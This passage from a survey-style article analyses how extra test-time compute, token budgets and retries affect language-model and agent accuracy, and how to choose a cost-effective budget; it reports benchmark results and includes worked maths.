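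The researchers therefore chose the method according to the question's difficulty. This used test-time compute more than four times as efficiently as best-of-N. With the same total computation, the model could also beat one 14 times its size, though only on problems where it already had some success. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the language model and the scorer. With a suitable method, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

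*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation for reasoning and search helps most when it produces different, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge or combine them. It also concludes that length by itself does not improve reasoning.

### Eight models on AIME and GPQA

In one of the broadest comparisons of these methods, Agarwal and colleagues tested six reasoning models and two others on GPQA Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They report generating over thirty billion tokens, but the token counts in their main results add up to well under one billion.

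They compared beam search with majority voting and with voting among only the shortest or longest chains. Their beam search ranked partial solutions by the probability the language model gave them, without a separate scorer. As the beam widened, accuracy fell sharply for R1 and QwQ-32B and more gently for the two models without reasoning training. For stronger reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy stayed flat or fell.

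For seven of the models, the published scores cover both a beam of eight and a vote among eight samples on four sets of questions. Voting scored higher in 24 of the 28 cases, and beam search in two. The two methods usually used similar numbers of tokens. With QwQ-32B, for example, each used a little over 100,000 tokens per question, but voting solved 87% of the second 2025 AIME paper and beam search solved 60%.

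This is strong evidence against ranking by probability, but little evidence about search guided by a good scorer. An experiment by Hariri and colleagues suggests why probability works poorly. They drew up to 80 answers per question from a Qwen3 model that was right 75.6% of the time with a single answer. With 80 answers, picking the one with the highest average log probability per token lowered accuracy to 65.8%. Picking by the log probability of the whole answer gave 77.5%, only slightly better than a single answer.

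Agarwal and colleagues also compared short and long chains of reasoning. They called a chain long if it was longer than the median for its model, and they split the problems into an easier and a harder half.

| Model | Easier, short | Easier, long | Harder, short | Harder, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| DAPO-32B | 80% | 54% | 5% | 5% |
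| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 47% | 22% | 12% | 6% |

On easier problems, short chains were more accurate for every model. On harder ones, long chains were more accurate for GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and R1-32B, which the researchers call "long-horizon" models. The advantage was large only for Qwen3-32B, and for R1-32B it was a single point. Long chains never did better for R1, QwQ-32B or DAPO-32B, which the researchers call "short-horizon" models.

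The researchers attribute the difference between the two groups to the reinforcement-learning methods used in training, but they didn't train any models to test this. R1-32B doesn't fit this explanation easily, because it was trained on R1's outputs but falls in the other group.

These chains also ended on their own, so the figures don't show how a different budget would affect accuracy. The researchers tried to allow for difficulty by using only problems with both short and long chains. But problems within each half still differ in difficulty, and the harder ones probably contributed more of the long chains.

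Keeping only the shortest chains had very uneven results. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 86.7% this way and 83.3% with a vote among all eight chains, a difference of one problem. Qwen3-32B scored 40% with the shortest chains and 90% with the full vote. The reported savings also look too large. The reported total for Qwen3-32B is about 3,900 tokens, but the selected chains were about 3,500 tokens long, and running eight chains in parallel to that length would use about 28,000.

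Agarwal and colleagues recommend majority voting for every type of model when the budget is large. When it is small, they recommend taking the first chain to finish for short-horizon and non-reasoning models, and a single ordinary chain for long-horizon models. These recommendations don't depend on problem difficulty, although difficulty was central in the study by Snell and colleagues. The two studies compared different methods, and only Snell and colleagues used a trained scorer, which helped at some difficulty levels and hurt at others.

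### Why the best-method curve cannot fall

Agarwal and colleagues' most general claim is that the best method's accuracy always rises with the budget. Whether this is an empirical finding depends on what it means for a method to fit "within" a budget.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, give a precise definition. Let $\theta$ be a setting, such as the number of samples to draw. Let $H(\theta)$ be its average cost and $M(\theta)$ its accuracy. For a budget $C$, they choose the setting with the highest accuracy among those that cost no more than $C$. The best-method curve is then

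$$B(C)=\max_{\theta:\;H(\theta)\le C} M(\theta).$$

A larger budget allows every setting that a smaller one allows, so the best score within the budget can't fall, even if every method gets worse with more computation. Suppose beam search is the only method available and scores 70%, 72%, 65% and 60% with beams of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The best scores within the budgets needed for those beams are 70%, 72%, 72% and 72%.

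The claim that the best-method curve never falls follows from this definition and needs no experiment to support it. Agarwal and colleagues nearly say this in their introduction, which states that any sound strategy improves with more compute "by definition". The claim would be empirical if every method had to spend its whole budget, or if "scales" meant that accuracy strictly increases. Agarwal and colleagues drew at most eight samples per question, so their experiments can't establish the empirical claim for large budgets.

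The test sets are also small. The 2024 AIME set has 30 problems and each of the two 2025 sets has 15, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 or 6.7 percentage points. For a model that solves 80% of such problems on average, the standard error from chance alone is about 7 points on 30 problems and 10 points on 15.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes this chance variation look like improvement. Suppose every setting has a true accuracy of 80%, and an evaluator tests each one separately on 30 problems. With a larger budget, the evaluator can test more settings, and reports only the highest score.

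| Settings that fit the budget | True accuracy of each | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 80% | 90% |

The reported curve rises by ten points even though more computation doesn't improve accuracy. This example assumes the scores are independent. In real studies, different settings often share questions and samples, so their errors are correlated, which usually makes the upward bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

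*SETS* has the same weakness. Its method draws several answers, has the model check and correct each one for up to ten rounds, and then takes a vote. For models without extended reasoning, Chen, Ren and colleagues considered 500 combinations, with up to 50 answers and ten rounds, and chose the best one for each budget on the same questions used to report accuracy. Plain majority voting had only 100 settings to choose from. This selection favours SETS, but it is unlikely to account for all of the reported gains of up to 10.9% over other methods.

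Researchers can address this problem by choosing the setting for each budget on one group of questions and measuring its accuracy on another. Hariri and colleagues likewise require researchers to fix tunable values on held-out data. A curve measured this way can fall, because a setting that looked best on the first group may do worse on the second. If it still rises, the gain is unlikely to come from the selection.

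## Do agents keep improving when they may spend millions of tokens?

An agent can learn something new at each step. It can run a program, read the error message and try again, while a model that only reasons can check its work only with more reasoning. Extra computation might therefore keep helping agents after it stops helping models that only reason. Agents' budgets also look much larger because evaluators usually count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads the history of its run at every step, so with a 100,000-token history it uses about 10 million tokens in 100 steps, even if it writes only a few hundred tokens each time.

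### Microsoft's early comparison

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task, including competition mathematics, calendar planning and mazes. The models either answered each question several times independently or revised their answers after feedback from a copy of the same model that had the right answer but didn't reveal it.

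With a perfect verifier, extra attempts helped every model. Making up to 50 times as many calls raised accuracy further, though by less on the hardest problems. But using more tokens did not reliably raise accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet their scores were within three points of each other.

The GPQA comparison is misleading. GPT-4o averaged 48.1% with one attempt and 74.2% when a perfect verifier chose among five, close to the best reasoning model's average of 77.7%. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. On logic problems where guessing rarely works, five attempts raised GPT-4o only from 13.0% to 35.1%, while the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96.1% with one attempt. All of these models are now obsolete.

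### Seven benchmarks, with caps of up to 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest measurements at token budgets as large as agents use. They ran three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. For two security benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results, bringing the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

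Long runs would normally overflow the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so the model wrote a summary to replace the older part of the history when it passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned). In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer was saved. A separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

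| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain above usual budget | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
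| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Short security exercises | 71 | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (one long security exercise) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

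When the usual budget is a range, we measure the gain from its upper end. "Still improving" means that accuracy rises by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

The two large gains varied a lot between models. The reported spreads, 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, were almost as large as the gains. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

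Weak and strong models can stop making progress for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, progress levelled off for both the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps.

Many runs also ended long before the cap. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. Almost no HealthBench run did ten million tokens of further work, so the plateau there doesn't show that such work is useless. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of runs without feedback reached the cap.

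Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. They solved more tasks, and did so more consistently across the five attempts. However, they used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis.

### Twenty-five percent or one point

In its July 2026 post, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points don't contradict this, because the paper starts from larger budgets, 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two ranges don't overlap. Together, the results mean that most of the improvement on these benchmarks comes before the upper end of the usual budgets.

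TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their agents had used by the time each limit would have applied. Their upper estimate, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. But the median limit is only 15 minutes, so most tasks probably receive closer to the lower estimate of about 930,000 tokens. An evaluator who uses the standard limits may therefore miss much more than 1.3 points.

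### Credit for the best submission

These curves can't fall, because they score each run by its best submission so far. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models settled on correct answers and kept them. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Resubmission accounts for a large part of the final scores. Between the first submission and the last, the share of runs with at least one correct answer rose by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Reaching 90% of the gain took three submissions on FrontierMath and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

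Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The lower figure is usually the relevant one, because a user with a hard question rarely has anyone to say that an answer is wrong. A programmer with good tests is closer to the feedback condition.

### Tasks that take people longer need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. It used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks, and plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. This number grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0.

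This can explain why a benchmark's accuracy rises smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold, below which the agent always fails and above which it always succeeds. Suppose that a task taking a person $h$ minutes needs $a h^{\gamma}$ tokens. A budget of $B$ tokens then covers tasks of up to $(B/a)^{1/\gamma}$ minutes. If the tasks range from $h_0$ to $h_1$ minutes and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share the agent can solve is

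$$F(B)=\frac{\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln(B/a)-\ln h_0}{\ln(h_1/h_0)}.$$

This is log-linear scaling, because multiplying $B$ by ten adds the same amount each time. For example, if tasks range from 1 to 1,000 minutes, $a$ is 10,000 tokens and $\gamma$ is 1, a budget of 100,000 tokens covers a third of the tasks, 1 million covers two thirds, and 10 million covers them all. With $\gamma$ equal to 0.7, each tenfold increase would add almost half of the tasks. The curve flattens once the budget covers the longest task, so accuracy should keep rising to larger budgets on a benchmark with long tasks than on one with only short tasks.

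AISI notes that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has tested only these two fields. The plot omits tasks that no agent solved, and if many of them need more tokens than the caps allowed, the true exponent could be higher. AISI's own illustration, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, also rises faster than the fitted exponent implies. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1, a week-long task would need 2,400 times as many tokens, which is millions or tens of millions rather than billions.

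Larger token budgets let agents complete longer tasks, but a lack of tokens is not the only reason they fail. AISI estimated how long security tasks could be, measured by the time a human needs, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. This is a sevenfold increase, whereas the fitted exponents imply at least a 20-fold increase if a lack of tokens were the only reason for failure.

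The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in this 80% length was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million.

### One long run or several short ones

A buyer can spend the same number of tokens on one long run or split them among several shorter, independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing their existing runs. They counted a task as solved if any of the shorter runs produced a correct answer, so their figures measure coverage.

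| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, each with a tenth of the budget | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The model answers questions in the first two benchmarks without tools, so even a short run can produce a good answer. On the other three, an agent needs many steps before it has anything worth submitting, so dividing a small budget leaves every run too short. Newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even at the cap.

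On the question-answering benchmarks, the comparison probably favours short runs. A single long run and ten short runs have the same token limit, but the single run often stops early when the model repeats itself, leaving most of its budget unused. The ten runs are likely to use more tokens.

A further problem is that some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably luck. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and for this analysis an answer needed about 0.38 to pass. Compared with stronger judges, its scores had errors in both directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not when the best of ten attempts counts. If the errors were normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.2 would pass 23% of the time. With ten such answers and independent errors, the chance that at least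 one passes would be 92%. The real errors were partly correlated, so the effect would be smaller. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy, because the judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, asked the same question about newer agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8. They used 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program, whose solutions can always be improved. Each agent had five sessions of up to 100 million tokens per problem.

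Because the problems have different scoring scales, the researchers used Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated side has the better solution. Independent sampling has an exact rate of improvement on this scale. Among $n+m$ independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of $n$ beats the best of $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$. The odds are $n/m$, which corresponds to a lead of

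$$400\log_{10}(n/m).$$

Repeated sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the problem.

All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, which is unsurprising because the ratings use the best solution found so far. Several agents initially gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all four had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. Once an agent fell below it, starting a new session would have been a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. In a programming contest that ran for days, the best human contestants kept improving after the agents had slowed down, and eventually overtook them.

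The turning point can guide how to divide a budget. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions with a total of 100 million tokens scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. By the Elo formula, the three sessions would have the better solution about 82% of the time against the long session and 89% of the time against the ten short ones.

Other tasks favour longer runs. *Infrathon* (2026) asked agents to make AI software run faster, and compared one long run with two or four shorter ones using the same total GPU-hours. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with a long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with shorter runs on three of them. The best split therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

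### Runs that stop making progress

An agent can keep using tokens without making progress. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a multi-agent system called CORAL tried to speed up a program for graphics chips. The run used a billion tokens in total, but the last improvement came after 231 million. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions included no tool calls. Restarting the agents didn't help, because CORAL resumed each agent's old conversation, in which the agent had already decided to stop.

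Zhang and colleagues built a system that avoids this by starting every agent afresh. An ordinary program stores the solutions and test results. One agent reads a summary of them and assigns experiments, and other agents run them without seeing the full history. On another program-optimisation task, with three runs of each method, the system reached the best competing method's final result with 93% fewer tokens.

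On four large software projects, the new system was behind the best rival after 175 million tokens and ahead after 700 million. The researchers ran each method only once on each project, because one run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Still, the ranking reversed on all four, so stopping at 175 million tokens would have put the rival first every time.

A larger token budget helps some agents, but others stop too early to use it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can build cheap tools that handle a large workload in place of an expensive model. Many runs reached the cap of 5 million tokens, and removing the cap improved some agents substantially. But one agent wrongly concluded that a workload of millions of items had only 49. It answered those and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped it.

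Agents can also keep improving but need far more tokens for each gain. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks on a computer, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks with roughly 37,000 output tokens each. Claude Opus scored higher but used many more tokens. Near the top of the best-method curve, one more point of accuracy required roughly ten times as many tokens as lower down.

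### Open problems in mathematics

Formal mathematics is a cleaner test of large budgets, because a proof checker can confirm a correct answer whenever it appears. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave agents 492 unsolved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers to prove or disprove in Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 with a limit of $200.

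The share of conjectures settled rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. At that rate, raising the limit from $50 to $200 would add about six points, so the rest of the difference between 30% and 44% must come from the newer model or chance differences in the subset. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent program changed the results.

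OpenAI's chart for the unit distance problem, an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, plots success against test-time compute on that single problem. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the model succeeded only half the time even with the largest token budget. At that rate, four independent attempts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one solution.

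*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) examines an OpenAI curve of success rate against reasoning tokens for an unnamed problem. Rybin found that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster than independent attempts would. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 19% of the time, so reasoning for twice as long is better only if it succeeds more than 19% of the time.

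Rybin also estimated that the unit distance proof cost less than $100 in computation. OpenAI published a 120-page summary of the reasoning. He assumed that the original was 20 times as long, or at most 2 million tokens, and applied a price of $50 per million. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and measured the success rate on this one after the model had solved it, so we can infer little from the result about what a typical open problem would cost.

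Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) avoided this selection in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing 68 conjectures in advance for their difficulty and mathematical interest. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two, while four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Total spending rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000, and the number of conjectures it had settled rose from two to five. Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so more attempts at the original limit would not have produced those proofs.

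More spending helped far more on some conjectures than on others. The model settled the first conjecture in all six attempts and the second in all four. It settled the third in two of four attempts and each of the remaining ones in one of three. It made 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures and settled none of them.

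## Is there a budget at which money is best spent?

A developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to stop spending while accuracy is still rising. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, an older system for programming contests. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't measure progress, because anyone can raise it by paying for more attempts.

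"AI Agents That Matter" compared three published coding agents with simple retry methods on HumanEval. One of these methods, "warming", gave GPT-4 up to five more tries when its program failed the example tests, with more randomness each time. Warming's accuracy was not significantly different from the best agent's. Two of the agents, LDB and Reflexion, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. HumanEval is an easy benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that elaborate agents may do better on harder programming tasks.

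Some costs, such as the cost of searching for a better prompt, are paid only once. Kapoor and colleagues searched for cheaper prompts for HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. At similar accuracy, the new prompts cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions, so whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many questions the agent will answer.

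### Putting a price on a correct answer

Suppose that a correct answer is worth *V* dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing. (A penalty for wrong answers can lower the best budget, as it did with imperfect checkers.) If accuracy at a budget of *x* dollars is *A*(*x*), the net value per problem is *V* · *A*(*x*) − *x*. Take a log-linear curve on which one dollar buys 20% accuracy and each tenfold increase adds ten points:

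$$A(x)=0.20+0.10\log_{10}x.$$

Net value peaks where the last dollar spent adds exactly one dollar of expected value:

$$\frac{0.10\,V}{x\ln 10}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x^*=\frac{0.10\,V}{\ln 10}\approx 0.0434\,V.$$

If a correct answer is worth $100, the best budget is $4.34, which gives 26% accuracy. If it is worth $10,000, the best budget is $434, which gives 46%. The best budget is proportional to *V*, the value of a correct answer, so the accuracy curve alone is not enough to find it.

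A buyer doesn't need to know *V* exactly. The table shows the net value at several budgets when a correct answer is worth $100.

| Budget | Accuracy | Net value per problem |
|---|---|---|
| $0.43 | 16.4% | $15.94 |
| $2.17 | 23.4% | $21.20 |
| $4.34 | 26.4% | $22.03 |
| $8.69 | 29.4% | $20.70 |
| $43.43 | 36.4% | −$7.05 |

Spending half or double the best budget leaves you little more than a dollar worse off. Spending ten times too much is far worse than spending ten times too little, because the cost keeps growing while accuracy improves more and more slowly.

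*V* can be very hard to estimate for research problems. In the experiment on Erdős conjectures described above, GPT-6 Astra settled three more conjectures for about an additional $200,000, or roughly $67,000 each. Whether that was a good use of money depends on what mathematicians would pay for those proofs.

### The cheapest successes

Another common rule is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. This seems to avoid the need for *V*, but it gives a very different answer. On the curve above, the cost per success is *x*/*A*(*x*), which is lowest where

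$$A(x)=x\,A'(x)=\frac{0.10}{\ln 10}\approx 0.0434.$$

The cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 cents, where accuracy is 4% and each success costs 63 cents. At the $4.34 budget, each success costs $16.46.

The rules disagree because cost per success leaves out the problems that remain unsolved. Suppose a buyer has 100 problems, each worth $100 if solved. At 3 cents per problem, the model solves about four for a total of $3, giving a net value of about $430. At $4.34 per problem, it solves about 26 for $434, giving a net value of about $2,200. The 22 extra answers cost about $20 each, which is far more than 63 cents but still well below the $100 each answer is worth.

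Minimising cost per success is the right rule for someone with a fixed amount of money and an unlimited supply of equally valuable problems. With $1,000, that person could try nearly 37,000 problems at about 3 cents each and solve about 1,600 of them. At $4.34 each, the same money would cover 230 problems and solve about 61. The rules give the same budget only if a correct answer is worth 63 cents, in which case the work barely covers its cost.

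### Why cost per success can fall and then rise

Retrying does not change the cost per success on a single problem. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a program stops at the first success or after *n* attempts. The expected cost, divided by the chance of success, is

$$\frac{c\left[1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}{1-(1-p)^n}=\frac{c\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]/p}{1-(1-p)^n}=\frac{c}{p}.$$

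The limit *n* cancels out. A higher limit means more spending on failures, but it produces more successes in exactly the same proportion.

On a mixture of problems, the cost per success rises because later attempts go increasingly to the hard ones. The table covers a mixture in which half the problems have a success rate of 0.5 and half have a rate of 0.01, at $1 per attempt. Its last column adds $3 per problem for preparation, such as reading a large codebase.

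| Attempts allowed | Problems solved | Cost per success | With $3 of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | $3.92 | $15.69 |
| 2 | 38.5% | $4.53 | $12.33 |
| 3 | 45.2% | $5.22 | $11.85 |
| 5 | 50.9% | $6.72 | $12.61 |
| 10 | 54.7% | $10.56 | $16.04 |
| 100 | 81.7% | $40.02 | $43.70 |

If a run needs no preparation, a single attempt gives the lowest cost per success. As the budget rises, cost per success falls before it rises only if a run must spend some minimum amount before it can succeed. A higher limit at first spreads that minimum over more successes, but later the spending on a growing share of hard problems outweighs the saving. The log-linear curve also has such a minimum because its accuracy is zero at one cent, so its cost per success is lowest slightly above that budget.

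*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, reports that real agents' cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cybersecurity, each ran models on their own hacking tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The pattern appeared on a set of difficult challenges from each organisation. AISI attributes it to small budgets producing few successes, and very large ones prolonging runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task at all.

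AISI suggests using the dip to choose an evaluation budget to avoid overspending, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may need to spend well past it. In the table above, the dip comes at three attempts, when the model has solved 45% of the problems, and a hundred attempts would solve 82%. In AISI's own tests, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The extra cost was modest for a government institute, since the average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. AISI also warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the position of a dip is uncertain.

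Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for measuring cost per success. In one challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run. Despite the low success rate, this comes to $224 per success, which many attackers could afford. A second challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, had a success rate of 4.16% and cost $965 per success.

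Much of that $965 came from letting failed runs continue. Successful runs on the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, but the average for all runs was $40.18 because the failures ran to a limit of 1,000 iterations. If every success had come within the first $10, a $10 cap would have reduced the cost per success to about $240 at most. These estimates may be fragile, because one success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% success rate, and a second success would then have roughly halved the cost per success.

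Cost per success is a useful measure only if an attacker can fail and try again. Irregular notes that criminals who attack many weakly defended systems can do this, while a government's hackers may get only one chance at a particular target before the defenders notice. In that case, the chance of success within a few attempts matters more than the average cost.

Ord proposed a similar measure for tasks of different lengths in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He defined an agent's "sweet spot" as the budget with the lowest cost per hour of human work, measured by how long a person would take to do the same task. His data came from a METR chart of the longest software tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate at each level of spending. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Grok 4's hourly cost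 rose to $13 by the start of its plateau, which Ord placed where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks by only 1%.

Ord cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high. His method can also overstate hourly cost because it divides the spending limit by the task length, and an agent that finishes early spends less than its limit.

### When to give up on a problem

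With a reliable checker, a buyer can decide after every failure whether to try again. The Beta distribution used earlier to explain coverage curves gives a simple rule. Before any attempts, the average success rate is α/(α + β). After *n* failures, the problem is more likely to be a hard one, and the estimated chance of success on the next attempt is α/(α + β + *n*). If each attempt costs *c*, another one is worthwhile while

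$$V\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}>c.$$

Looking only one attempt ahead is enough here. Every failure lowers the estimate, so once an attempt is not worth its price, no later attempt will be either. The table uses the benchmark from the earlier coverage example, with α = 0.3 and β = 1.

| Value of a success, in attempts | Give up after | Problems solved | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|
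| 10 | 2 failures | 33% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 29 failures | 68% | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 299 failures | 84% | 68.9 |

Solving the inequality for *n* gives a limit of about α*V*/*c* attempts, so a buyer should spend at most about α*V* on one problem. On this benchmark, that is about 30% of what a correct answer is worth. As with the log-linear curve, the best budget grows in proportion to *V*.

The rule is different when answers have degrees of quality and the buyer keeps the best one so far. *BEACON* (2025) applies a classical result from the economics of search to this case. If the best score so far is *z* and new scores have density *f*, the expected improvement from one more sample is

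$$H(z)=\int_z^\infty (y-z)\,f(y)\,dy.$$

The best policy is to stop once *H*(*z*) is at most the price of a sample. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *H*(*z*) is (1 − *z*)²/2. At a price of 0.02, the buyer should accept the first score of at least 0.8, which takes five samples on average. At a quarter of that price, the threshold rises to 0.9, which takes ten samples on average. A run of low scores doesn't lower the threshold, because the buyer already knows how scores are distributed. In the Beta example, failures matter because the buyer learns from them how hard the problem is.

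Both rules treat checking as free, but running a large test suite or asking an expert can cost more than generating the answer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a buyer who first sees a cheap score for each candidate and then decides whether to pay for a proper check. The best policy is to check a candidate only if its chance of being right is at least

$$\tau^*=\frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{expected total cost of finding a right answer}}.$$

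Suppose a scored candidate costs $1 and a check costs $5. Half the candidates have a 20% chance of being right, and the rest have a 2% chance. Checking every candidate costs $6 per candidate and finds that 11% are right, so a right answer costs about $55. Checking only the better half costs an average of $3.50 per candidate and finds right answers among 10% of all candidates, so a right answer costs $35. The threshold for checking a candidate is then a 5/35, or 14%, chance of being right, and the weaker candidates fall below it.

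Stopping early can lose right answers if the check is imperfect. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured this on tasks where a model writes a program to reproduce a set of worked examples, and the program then predicts the answer to a new case. With up to 16 programs per task, stopping at the first one that reproduced every example saved 73% of the budget but solved ten fewer tasks than using the whole budget, because that program was often wrong on the new case. Waiting for two such programs that made different predictions saved 38% and solved as many tasks as using the whole budget.

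### Sharing one budget among many problems

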